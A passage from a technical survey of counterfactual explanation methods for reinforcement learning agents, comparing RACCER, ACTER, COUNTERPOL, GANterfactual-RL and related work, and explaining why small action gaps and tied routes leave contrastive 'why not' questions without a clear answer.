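The older method mostly performs at chance level. The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so if requests were spread evenly over the actions, images unrelated to the requested action would still be valid about 20% and 17% of the time. Even so, the method's images helped people identify the agent that couldn't see its ship, perhaps because, as Huber and colleagues suggest, the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged.

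GANterfactual-RL does much better, but between 30% and 54% of its images don't lead the agent to choose the action they are supposed to explain. This is probably partly because $D_{cls}$ only approximates the agent, so the agent may choose a different action from the one $D_{cls}$ predicts. The test itself may also cause some failures. These agents take the last four frames as input so that they can detect motion, but the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues copy that frame four times, so the agent receives a scene where nothing moves.

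In *SAFE-RL*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) try to limit the changes to the parts of the image that most influence the decision. They compute a saliency map, which marks those pixels in recent frames, and use it to guide the generative model. The method is intended for automated driving, where an explanation that changes the whole road would be of little use. However, it depends on the map being accurate, and Olson and colleagues cite earlier findings that saliency maps alone can mislead people about an agent.

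### Two squares away, or ten moves

All of these methods look for a state that resembles the original. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) implement their proposal to also count the actions needed to reach that state. One of their test environments is a five-by-five grid where the agent has to shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot only when it is in the dragon's row or column and nothing is between them. The middle column can contain trees and walls. The agent can chop these down but is penalized for it, and they sometimes come back.

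Suppose the agent (A) is next to a wall (#) and the dragon (D) is on the other side:

```
. . . . .
. . # . .
. . # . .
. . # . .
. A # . D
```

Chopping walls is expensive, so this agent moves up to walk around them. The user asks why it didn't shoot. There are at least three states in which it would have done so:

| Changed state | Difference in features | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is two squares further right, past the wall | One coordinate, by 2 | 10 moves without chopping |
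| The wall beside the agent is gone | One square | 1 chop, which this agent avoids |
| The agent is in the top right corner, above the dragon | Both coordinates, by 3 and 4 | 7 moves |

The corner is the most distant of the three when distance is measured by features, although the agent is heading there. A user who hears "it would have shot from two squares to the right" will probably expect a shot in two moves, and might think the agent is malfunctioning when it walks away from the dragon.

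### Searching over sequences of actions

RACCER avoids this by searching for a sequence of actions *A* that leads from the original state to one where the policy chooses *a′*. It scores each sequence on three criteria, and lower is better for all of them:

- *reachability*, $R=\text{len}(A)$, is the number of actions in the sequence;
- *fidelity*, $F=1-\prod_{a\in A}\text{softmax}(Q)[a]$, is low when the agent would be likely to take these actions itself;
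- *stochastic certainty*, $S=1-P[\pi(s')=a']$, is the chance that the agent will not choose *a′* at the end of the sequence.

After scaling *R* to lie between 0 and 1, the method combines them in a weighted sum, $L=\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S$.

Fidelity is meant to exclude misleading explanations. In Gajcin and Dusparic's example, an agent has to pick up either a red or a blue key before opening a door. If the agent prefers the blue key, "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is a poor explanation. In the dragon game, fidelity counts against the state where the agent has chopped down the wall.

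Certainty matters because the world can change while the agent is on its way. If a wall had a 5% chance at each step of appearing on the open square at the top, the square would have only about a 77% chance of still being open when the agent reached it five moves later.

The search builds a tree with the original state at its root. In each round, it follows the branches to a promising state, using a rule that balances revisiting high-scoring branches against exploring rarely tried ones. It then simulates every action from that state, scores the results and passes the scores back up the tree. To estimate certainty, it runs each sequence ten times, so the estimate is rough, typically off by about 13 percentage points for a sequence that works 77% of the time. After 300 rounds, it removes every state where the policy doesn't choose *a′* and returns the best remaining one.

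Anyone reimplementing this should check the signs. The printed estimate of *S* is the share of simulations that succeed, but by definition it should be the share that fail. The published weights are all −1, which favours short sequences only if the search maximises *L*, but the text describes minimising *L*.

The fidelity formula also depends on the scale of the rewards. For the robot in room 3, where the three Q-values are −1, 1 and 0.9, it gives the door to the table a probability of 49%, even if the robot always takes that door. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise this to 73% without changing the robot's behaviour. Using the actual policy would be more accurate for an agent that always takes its best action. But if the world has no randomness either, the only sequence with perfect fidelity is the one the agent is about to follow. The counterfactual state then becomes a forecast,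 such as "it will shoot in seven moves", which may be useful but doesn't explain what is stopping the agent from shooting now.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in the dragon game and in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with slippery squares:

| | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
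| Requests with an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Realistic states | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Reachability, *R* | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Stochastic certainty, *S* | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER gets perfect validity and realism scores by design, because it discards invalid states and the simulator can't produce impossible ones. The reachability scores are more informative. If the scaling divides by the limit of 20 actions, RACCER's counterfactuals are about three actions away on average. Counterfactuals that a search from the original state misses get the worst possible score, 1, so GANterfactual-RL's scores of nearly 1 mean that the search found almost none of its counterfactuals. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, which may put it at a disadvantage here.

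Most of RACCER's missing answers are for requests that have no counterfactual. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, a well-trained agent never needs to go left. Such cases account for 80 of the 123 missing answers in the dragon game and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake. That leaves 43 real failures in 500 requests (8.6%) and 5 in 400 (1.25%, though the paper gives 0.0125%). GANterfactual-RL produces a picture for every request, even when no counterfactual exists because the agent would never take the requested action.

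Both methods have trouble with a half-trained agent. In Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL's validity dropped from 46% to 20%, probably because an agent that acts erratically doesn't divide the states into clear domains. RACCER's counterfactuals stayed valid, but it found one for only 43.5% of requests. Developers often need explanations because an agent is not yet working, so this weakness affects them directly.

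In the doctoral thesis *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) refines the measure of distance to account for unreliable actions. If an action works only one time in five, the agent needs five attempts on average, so a state one such action away can be further, on average, than a state two reliable actions away. The thesis also adds the forward and backward versions of RACCER, which replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of action sequences and repeatedly varies them and selects the best.

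### Asking what the world should have looked like

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) get the changed state from the agent's own experience. They train the agent with DreamerV3, a method in which the agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a *reverse world model*, which takes a state and the action that led to it and predicts the state before. They train it on the same recordings as the ordinary model, but in reverse order and without the rewards.

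When a user asks why the agent didn't take *a′*, the forward model predicts the state that *a′* would have led to. The reverse model then works backwards from that state to the one the agent would have needed to be in to choose *a′*. The user sees this earlier state as an image.

Singh and colleagues tried this in a Minecraft-like game where agents collect ingredients for a fictional coffee recipe. They trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed or took an inefficient route. The generated images showed the kitchen as it had been during training. People who saw them were much better at identifying what had changed.

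Unlike the other methods, this one shows a user how to change the agent's surroundings. In the paper's hypothetical warehouse, a user discovers that a pallet's colour affects the robot's behaviour and can get the desired behaviour by changing the colour, without any retraining.

But the procedure doesn't test whether the policy would choose *a′* in the predicted state, and doesn't try to keep that state close to the actual one. In principle, going one step forward with *a′* and one step back could return the original state, since *a′* leads from that state to the one predicted by the forward step. The reverse model presumably returns something else because it learned from the agent's history, in which *a′* usually followed a different scene. That works well for agents that Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted to a single kitchen. For an agent trained in hundreds of kitchens, the predictions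 would be less definite, and the reverse model might return the scene the user is looking at. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions depend on the agent's training experience, and that counterfactuals far outside it might require broader exploration.

### Choosing a method

If the agent sees images and there is no simulator, a generative model is the practical choice. GANterfactual-RL is simpler than Olson and colleagues' method, produces valid counterfactuals more often, and doesn't need access to the agent's network. With any generator, it is worth running every generated image through the agent and discarding those for which it doesn't choose *a′*. This takes a fraction of a second and prevents the most serious error, an explanation that makes a false claim about the policy.

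If the state is a list of features, there is more choice. Gajcin and colleagues adapted GANterfactual-RL to such lists and compared it with three versions of RACCER on their bike-sharing scheme, which has 38 features:

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER, forward | RACCER, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 1 ms | 191 s | 35 s | 71 s |
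| Plausible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

At these speeds, preparing GANterfactual-RL takes about as long as generating 1,650 explanations with the forward version of RACCER. RACCER is quicker overall for an investigation of a few dozen decisions, but it's too slow for someone who needs an answer before the agent's next move. Simple rules can catch many of the implausible states, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bikes than it has docks. Both methods change too many features to describe in a sentence. Even the tree search changes about 12 of the 38.

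These results come from favourable conditions. Gajcin and colleagues chose 100 states with a large difference in value between the best and worst actions, and counted any change of action as a success. Each of the 250 possible actions specifies a source, a destination and a number of bikes, so a state where the agent moves seven bikes instead of eight counts as a counterfactual. The task is harder when a user asks about a particular alternative action.

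RACCER also needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Many simulators can only start from the beginning of an episode, and Gajcin and colleagues had to add this ability to theirs. The reverse world model doesn't need a simulator to produce an explanation, but it has to be trained alongside the agent, so it isn't suitable for a finished agent whose training data are gone.

Finally, it matters whether the user wants insight or advice. The missing ghost in Pac-Man gives insight even if the player can't remove the ghost. For advice, the state has to be reachable, and it matters who has to reach it. RACCER counts the agent's actions, which suits a dispatcher who can override the bike-sharing system, but not a passenger who can't take the wheel of a self-driving taxi. Someone working next to a robot may be able to move a pallet, and the reverse world model comes closest to fitting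 that case. However, Singh and colleagues tested only whether people could find the cause of a failure, not whether they could then correct the agent's behaviour.

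## Changing the sequence of actions or the policy itself

In the six-room task, a robot that goes left into room 1 and left again through the exit could have avoided failure by changing either move. An action contrast considers only one of these moves at a time. Few methods produce a counterfactual sequence, which covers the whole run. Saulières found six works that do, and they either take the alternative sequence from the user's question or search for it with an evolutionary algorithm or dynamic programming. Other methods change the policy itself, or compare two runs to explain the reward function behind it.

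### Repairing a failed run

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, ask what the agent could have done differently to avoid a failure. The user first defines failure as a function *F*(*s*), which is 1 in failed states (a car crash, say) and 0 in all others. The method goes back *k* steps from the failure and looks for a sequence *A\** to replace the *k* actions that the agent took from there. It judges each candidate on five criteria:

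- *validity*: the new actions don't end in failure when the rest of the episode, such as the weather or the other drivers, stays as it was;
- *proximity*: the new actions are close to the old ones;
- *sparsity*: few actions change;
- *recency*: the changes come late in the sequence, because people tend to imagine changing the most recent events;
- *stochastic uncertainty*: despite its name, this is the probability that the new actions also avoid failure under other random conditions, so higher is better.

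When the actions are discrete, proximity is the number of changed actions divided by *k*, so it adds nothing to sparsity.

Recency can decide between the robot's two repairs, which counting changes could not. The printed formula for recency gives every change the same weight, but the published results only make sense if each change counts in proportion to how many steps before the failure it comes:

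$$R(A,A^*)=\frac{2}{k(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[a_{n-i}\neq a^*_{n-i}\right]$$

With *k* = 2, the recency score is 1/3 for changing the robot's second move and 2/3 for changing its first. Lower scores are better, so recency selects the exit.

A valid repair may not reach the goal, because validity only requires that the sequence not end in a failed state. For example, "left, then stay put" is a valid repair for the robot even though it leaves the robot in room 1, and it does as well as "left, then right" on every other criterion. It therefore helps to let the policy continue from the end of a repaired sequence to see whether it reaches the goal.

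To avoid having to weight the criteria, Gajcin and Dusparic use an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II. It looks for sequences that no other sequence *dominates*, meaning that no other is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The search has four steps:

1. Create a population of sequences by adding noise to the original actions.
2. Combine and mutate these to produce new ones.
3. Pool the old and new sequences, and fill the next population starting with those that nothing dominates.
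4. If there isn't room for a whole group of equally good sequences, keep the ones that differ most from the rest.

Validity is a fixed requirement, and the other four criteria are objectives. The user gets several repairs, such as one that slows the car down and one that changes lanes.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method in two simulators. In the highway simulator, the agent had five driving actions and crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. In the farm simulator, the agent watered or harvested a tomato plant, which died in 62 of 2,000 runs. They compared the method with five simpler ones, each of which picks one important action, such as one the agent was unsure about, and tries random replacements for it.

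| | Highway, ACTER | Highway, simpler methods | Farm, ACTER | Farm, simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 89% | 15–53% | 100% | 0–92% |
| Repairs per failure | 2.36 | 1.23–1.72 | 2.04 | 1 at most |
| Share of actions changed | 30% | 20% | 42% | 10% |
| Chance of working in other conditions | 85% | 61–76% | 0% | 0% |

On the highway, the search went back five steps. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are only 3,125 possible sequences, few enough to try them all. ACTER used a population of 50 and five generations, so it tried roughly 300 sequences per crash and may have missed repairs for some of the 11% of crashes it left unexplained. A search like this is necessary on the farm, where 11 actions and a window of ten steps make about 26 billion sequences.

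The zeros in the last row are puzzling because Gajcin and Dusparic describe ACTER in the text as the most robust method in both environments. They also report that harvesting sooner often prevents the failure, and that ought to work in more than one kind of weather, although a fixed list of waterings could well kill the plant in different weather.

In a user study of ACTER, 60 people saw crashes with explanations. One group saw ACTER's repairs, and the other saw which action to change but not its replacement. On nine new crashes, the first group identified the right action 42.59% of the time and the second 42.22%. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one answer in 270. The first group corrected the failure slightly less often (17.03% against 18.5%) but reported significantly more confidence. Every test crash had only one sequence that would have prevented it, so the study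 doesn't show whether a choice of repairs helps.

Counterfactuals are easier to find for a failed run, since several small changes would often fix it, while few small changes may make a successful run fail. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) applies counterfactuals to successful runs in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and Lunar Lander, where it lands a spacecraft. The deviations generated from the run ranked highest by the paper's new importance measure took longer in Acrobot and earned less reward in Lunar Lander. Some deviations from the run ranked highest by an older measure, based on Q-values, did better than the run itself. It is sensible to check for better deviations before presenting a run as the best the agent could do.

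ACTER can hold chance events fixed because it has access to the simulator. An earlier method by Tsirtsis, De and Rodriguez (2021) holds them fixed using a causal model of the environment, and changes at most *k* actions. Because such a model may be wrong, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses a set of possible models. It finds a policy that changes the fewest actions needed to guarantee a chosen expected reward, even under the worst model in the set. This policy can react to events, unlike ACTER's fixed list of actions.

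### Insulin doses and engine thrust

Counting changed actions doesn't work well when the actions are quantities, since adding a thousandth of a unit of insulin would count as much as doubling the dose. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the size of each change relative to the original action:

$$D=\sum_{j}\frac{|a'_j-a_j|}{\delta+|a_j|}$$

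Here $a_j$ is the original action at step *j*, $a'_j$ is the new one and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Doubling a dose adds about 1 to the distance, whether the dose was large or small. But if the original dose was zero, even a tiny injection can add a great deal, so the measure discourages giving insulin at steps where the agent gave none.

The aim is to find a run that starts in the same state as the original, earns more total reward, and has the smallest possible *D*. In the paper's example, the original run covers one hour of a simulated patient's blood glucose and earns a reward of 12.8, while a counterfactual earns 13.7 at a distance of 1.13. If that distance were spread evenly over the hour's 20 doses, each dose would change by about 6%.

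Dong and colleagues train a new policy that can produce counterfactuals for a whole set of recorded runs, instead of searching for each run separately. The policy is trained to maximise $G-\lambda D$, where *G* is the total reward of a run and λ is the weight given to the distance *D*. They use TD3, a standard training algorithm for numerical actions, and subtract the distance penalty from the last reward of each run.

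This differs slightly from the original problem, because it trades off a better result against distance. With λ = 1, the value used in the diabetes experiments, the example counterfactual scores 13.7 − 1.13 = 12.57, while repeating the original doses would score 12.8, so the training objective ranks the counterfactual lower. A small enough λ would reverse this ranking. The test for a successful counterfactual has the opposite weakness, since it accepts any gain in reward, however small.

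The method can also follow fixed rules, such as a prescription to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. It withholds the states covered by a rule from the learner and applies the rule whenever the patient is in one of them. Dong and colleagues tried the method with and without such rules, and also reran the original policy. The table gives the share of test runs for which at least one generated run earned more reward than the original run.

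| | Diabetes, one patient | Diabetes, three patients | Lunar Lander, one gravity | Lunar Lander, three gravities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed rule | 53% | 44% | 81% | 82% |
| Original policy in the restricted states | 47% | 40% | 65% | 54% |
| Fixed action in the restricted states | 53% | 48% | 31% | 42% |
| Rerunning the original policy | 44% | 39% | 61% | 50% |

Rerunning the policy that produced the original run, without trying to improve on it, gave a better run in 39% to 61% of cases. The diabetes test set has 18 runs, so the method's nine-percentage-point lead for a single patient amounts to fewer than two runs. Its lead in Lunar Lander is larger, but that test set has only 12 runs. Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), gives a success rate of "over 50–80%", which roughly fits the version without fixed rules but not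 the others.

The method needs no causal model, which makes it easier to apply, but without one, a counterfactual run may earn a higher reward because random events turned out differently. Before telling a doctor that other doses would have worked better, one should simulate both sets of doses many times and compare the average rewards.

### The smallest change to a policy

A developer may want to know why a policy performs as it does in general, not why one run failed. COUNTERPOL, which Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, finds a small change to the policy that brings its average return to a chosen level, better or worse. The *return* is the total discounted reward of a run. Writing $J_\pi$ for the average return of policy π, and $\pi_0$ for the original policy, the method minimises

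$$\left|J_\pi-R_{\text{target}}\right|+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

The first term is the distance from the target. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states visited. The formula has the same form as Wachter and colleagues' loan formula, with a policy in place of the applicant. The method runs the current policy for a few episodes, estimates its return, and adjusts the network's parameters to raise or lower that return.

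The second term can keep the policy so close to the original that it never reaches the target return. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace $\pi_0$ with the current policy at regular intervals, after every ten updates in most environments. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between replacements but not how far it moves in total, so the final policy may be far from the original and needn't be the nearest one with the target return. Measuring the KL divergence between the original and final policies would show this distance.

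They also prove that when the target is the highest possible return, this procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a family of standard training methods that limit how much each update can change a policy. The counterfactual is then the policy that ordinary further training would produce. It can still be informative, because it shows what the original policy has yet to learn.

In three simple control tasks, the method reached every target from every starting policy. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it raised one policy's return from 235.6 to 450.6 for a target of 450. The algorithm stops only when the return is close to the target, so these results show that it converges, but not that the changes to the policy are small. Nearby targets usually took less work, but not always. Lowering a CartPole policy's return from 368 to 50 took 108 rounds, while lowering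 it to 250 took 1,340, so it may be easier to make a good policy fail than to give it a specific middling return. With ten updates per round and ten episodes per update, the longer search used about 134,000 simulated episodes.

The results for two harder tasks are more useful as explanations:

| Task | Original policy | Higher target | Lower target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Starts slowly, drops quickly from halfway, lands near the right-hand flag | Descends evenly and lands further left, between the flags | Starts fast, falls freely and lands outside the flags |
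| BipedalWalker | Kneels on its right leg and steps with its left | Walks upright and faster | Kneels more, drags itself along and sometimes falls |

A developer could reasonably conclude that the lander should control its descent better and aim further left. However, the researchers wrote these descriptions after watching the policies, while COUNTERPOL itself outputs only another neural network. Many different policies can also have the same return, so another training run might have reached the same target by different means.

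For the same reason, the method can't explain a choice between equally good routes. A robot that always takes the left-hand route through the six rooms gets the same return as one that always goes right, so no target return would require a change from one to the other. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing the return with a measure of some behaviour. One could then ask for the smallest change that makes the robot go right half the time. The weight β still needs tuning for each task, and Deshmukh and colleagues' values range from 1 to 100,000.

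If the goal is a particular outcome, the target can also be the probability of reaching it. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes work by Kobialka and colleagues that computes the smallest changes needed for a strategy to reach desirable states with high probability. Such a target is closer to what a user would ask of the six-room robot than a target return is.

### Comparing runs to explain a reward function

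So far we have assumed that the reward function is given, but designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they may train a network to infer the reward from human demonstrations or preferences. This learned function can be wrong. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user two short runs from the same state and the average reward that the function gives each. If the function gives a car 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the user can guess that it penalises swerving.

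They choose these pairs by a weighted sum of six criteria:

| Criterion | What the search favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward, in either direction |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings in the two runs |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those the user has already seen |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
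| Realisticness | A counterfactual that earns more than the original |
| Sparsity | Short runs |

The validity and realisticness criteria can cancel out. The swerving car gains 2 points for validity and loses 2 for realisticness, so with equal weights and before any rescaling, this pair's combined score on the two is 0, the same as for a pair with equal rewards. A counterfactual that earned 2 more than the original would score 4. The most informative weights, 0.98 for validity and 0.30 for realisticness, reduce this imbalance.

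Wehner and colleagues describe state importance as negative entropy, which is highest where the policy strongly favours one action, but the printed expression, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, is ordinary entropy. Maximising entropy would start the comparison where the policy's action probabilities are most even, which includes many states where actions tie.

One of the two search methods tested adapts Monte Carlo tree search and works much like the tree search in RACCER. It tries every state of the original run as a starting point and has an extra action that ends the comparison. The other, simpler method forces the agent off its original path for three steps, then follows the policy until a random stopping point. The tree search did better on the paper's quality score but took about 15 seconds per explanation, compared with about 5 for the simpler method.

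The test environment is a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues seven people and can use a fire extinguisher. Wehner and colleagues learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations, then generated pairs of runs to explain it. To measure how informative the pairs were, they used a neural network as a stand-in for a human. The network received 46 features of each run, such as the number of people saved, and learned from 800 pairs to predict each run's reward and the difference in reward between the two runs in a pair.

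On new pairs, the correlation between the network's predictions and the true values was at most 0.60, so the predictions explained at most about 36% of the variation in reward. The network predicted best after training on pairs from the tree search and worst after training on randomly generated pairs. When a linear model replaced the network, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, and pairs from the simpler search led to better predictions than pairs from the tree search. The ranking of the two search methods therefore depends on who or what is learning from the explanations.

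Among the six criteria, a high weight on validity was most closely associated with informative explanations. Sparsity made little difference, though people may need short examples more than a network does. The experiments don't show that the pairing itself helps, because Wehner and colleagues compared their pairs with random pairs rather than with the same number of single runs.

### What each method needs

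| Method | Question it answers | Simulator | Access to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTER | How could this run have avoided failure? | Must restart a few steps before the failure and repeat the same chance events | None beyond the recorded actions |
| Dong and colleagues | Which slightly different quantities would have earned more? | Must restart from the first state of each recorded run | None, unless the fixed rule is the agent's own policy |
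| COUNTERPOL | What small change would bring the policy to this level of performance? | Ordinary runs from the usual starting states | The policy's parameters and gradients, with actions chosen by probability |
| Wehner and colleagues | Which behaviour does the reward function favour? | Must restart from any state in a run | The policy's action probabilities and the reward function's output, but no gradients |

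COUNTERPOL requires the least from the simulator and the most from the agent. It can't handle a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the new policy gives that action zero probability. Dong and colleagues also use gradients, but only those of networks they train themselves, so their method works even if the original agent is a closed product.

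None of the four methods, as tested, works from recorded data alone. Dong and colleagues could try out insulin doses because they had a patient simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest building a model of the environment from past data when there is no simulator. A hospital that did this would have to check the model first, since a change that works only because the model is wrong could harm the next patient.

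## Why the contrast vanishes when many routes reach the goal

In room 0 of the six-room task, the robots trained by Cruz and colleagues had a clear preference at one stage of training but lost it as they improved. After 50 attempts without random moves, the success probabilities were 48% for the left door, 70% for the right door and 64% for staying put. A robot could then answer "Why not left?" by saying that going right was 22 percentage points more likely to succeed. After 300 attempts, all three actions had similar Q-values, above 0.6, and success probabilities near 90%. The robot still has to choose a door, but it can no longer use these numbers to explain why it didn't go left.

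The early gap came from the order in which the robots explored the building. In the version with random moves, they happened to try the left-hand route first, and the left door was ahead by 69% to 51% after 50 attempts, but that gap also closed.

A perfect robot would get neither 0.6 nor 90%. These robots choose by a softmax rule, and staying put lowers the expected return so little that they do it more than a third of the time in the middle rooms. Solving the value equations for the published settings gives about 0.72 for each door of room 0 and 0.63 for staying, which fits the results. A robot with these values takes an exit only about once in a thousand attempts, so the 90% doesn't reflect how often it fails. The memory-based figure still includes early failures, and the introspection formula converts 0.72 and 0.63 into 93% and 90%.

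Cruz and colleagues' example explanations for room 0 use the numbers from attempt 50. In a demonstration with a real robot, the user heard that the robot had moved right because moving right had a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. The explanation left out the other door, which leads to a mirror-image route.

### What a wasted move costs

Suppose every move works as intended, there is no deadline, and the agent plays perfectly after its first action. The probability of success is then 0 if that action leads to a *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, and 1 otherwise. Any two actions that avoid dead ends therefore have the same probability of success, however different their routes are.

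Q-values contain a little more information, because discounting penalises delay. Let the only reward be 1, on reaching the goal, and let the goal be *n* moves away, counting the present one. The best action is worth $\gamma^{n-1}$. An action that adds *k* moves to the journey is worth $\gamma^{n+k-1}$, so the action gap is

$$\gamma^{n-1}-\gamma^{n+k-1}=\gamma^{n-1}\,(1-\gamma^{k})$$

In room 0, where *n* is 3 and γ is 0.9, this gives a gap of 0.081 between going through a door and staying put. The table shows the gap for one wasted move at other distances and discount factors.

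| Moves to the goal | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.0098 | 0.0010 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0083 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |

When γ is close to 1, a delay barely reduces the value of the reward. With a lower γ, the delay matters near the goal, but from far away the reward itself is worth almost nothing. No discount factor avoids both problems. When the goal is *n* moves away, the gap in value caused by one wasted move is largest at γ = 1 − 1/*n*, where it is only about 0.37/*n* for large *n*. At twenty moves, the gap can't exceed 0.019.

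The size of the gap also varies a lot between states. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied why agents with low discount factors often learn badly. The usual explanation was small action gaps, so they multiplied all rewards by 100 in one test and added 100 to all action values in another. Neither change made much difference. They concluded that the problem was how unevenly the gaps are spread over the states, and proposed learning the logarithms of the values instead.

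The same unevenness makes raw gaps hard to explain. With γ = 0.9, a wasted move 50 moves from the goal produces less than a hundredth of the gap produced by one 3 moves from the goal. The introspection formula happens to remove this variation, because it also takes a logarithm. Each wasted move lowers the reported success probability by $\tfrac12\log_{10}(1/\gamma)$ wherever the agent is, or 2.3 percentage points at γ = 0.9 and 0.2 points at γ = 0.99. At the higher value, a ten-move detour lowers the probability by about 2 points, which is less than the estimators disagreed by in room 0.

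### One departure or a habit

Van Seijen and colleagues define the action gap as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, but a user may ask about any action, and a tie removes the answer only for the tied actions. If a room has two doors that lead to the goal equally fast and a third that opens onto a stairwell the robot would fall down, the gap is zero, but "Why not the third door?" still has a good answer.

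How long the agent keeps taking the alternative action also matters. As *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out, an action gap measures the value lost by departing from the best action just once. The agent then returns to its usual policy and makes up most of what it would otherwise lose. Staying in room 0 once loses 0.081. Staying there every time loses the full 0.81, because the robot never reaches the table. A user who asks "Why don't you wait?" may mean either, and only the second has a strong answer. Neither version of the question has an answer when it is about the two doors.

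*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that when the gap between two actions' values is small, an algorithm can easily confuse them but loses little by picking the wrong one. The ranking of near-equal actions may also change during training. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Schaul and colleagues that training updates in deep value-based methods frequently change the relative values of actions. Two copies of an agent saved a few minutes apart could then prefer different doors, and a user who asked both of them "Why not left?" would need two different explanations for the same building.

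### Counting the routes

Room 0 has two good routes, but larger spaces have far more. Take an empty grid of 10 by 10 squares, where an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right one. Every shortest route has 18 moves, 9 to the right and 9 down, in any order. The number of such orders is

$$\binom{18}{9}=48{,}620$$

Moving right and moving down are exactly tied in 81 of the 99 squares other than the goal. In the other 18, which make up the rest of the bottom row and the right-hand column, only one of the two moves brings the agent closer to the goal. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, the coin decides nearly 15 of its 18 moves on average.

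An action contrast still works for moves left or up, since each adds two moves to the journey. But few people would ask about those moves, because users tend to ask about alternatives that look sensible. In an open space, sensible alternatives take the same number of moves to reach the goal as the agent's choice.

Many shortest routes can remain even when there are obstacles. A diagonal wall across this grid, with a single opening four squares right and four squares down from the start, still leaves 17,640 of them. However, once the agent is level with the opening, it can explain its next move, because continuing past the opening would mean having to come back.

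Exact ties like these occur only when the layout is regular and every move takes the same time. In a real warehouse, one aisle is usually a bit longer than another, so the ties become near-ties. The agent then has a reason for its choice, but only because the route saves a second or two.

### Driving and shooting games

People who design training algorithms have known for years that many decisions hardly matter. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network around this observation. One half estimates the value of the state, *V*(*s*), and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than the rest, *A*(*s*, *a*). The network then combines them:

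$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\Bigl(A(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a'}A(s,a')\Bigr)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The benefit is that the network can learn that a state is good without learning it again for every action. In a test with three connected corridors, Wang and colleagues added up to 15 extra actions that did nothing. The two-part network estimated the values about as well as an ordinary one when there were 5 actions, and better when there were 10 or 20.

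In their example from the driving game Enduro, the choice between steering left and right matters only when a collision is near. They mapped which parts of the image influenced each half of the network. The half that compares actions responded to a car immediately in front, but the image had little influence on it when the road was clear. An answer to "Why not left?" on a clear road therefore has almost no difference between the actions to describe.

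How common such moments are depends on the game. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how much reward an agent loses when it takes several random actions in a row. For one agent playing the shooting game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest safety margins contained 47% of the losses, about 17 times as much per decision as the other 95%. Those other decisions still accounted for about half of the losses, but a typical one was much more forgiving than the average over all decisions.

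Ayala and colleagues state the problem most directly and report the only per-action success probabilities for an Atari game. In the opening state of Space Invaders, their agents' Q-values ranged from 6.85 to 7.15, which the introspection formula converted to probabilities from 67.8% to 68.8%. They write that such similar numbers may be difficult to use in counterfactual explanations. They hypothesize that, in a game this complex, the agent can begin a winning sequence with any action.

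The one-point spread doesn't depend on the formula's doubtful reference reward *R*, because *R* cancels out when one probability is subtracted from another:

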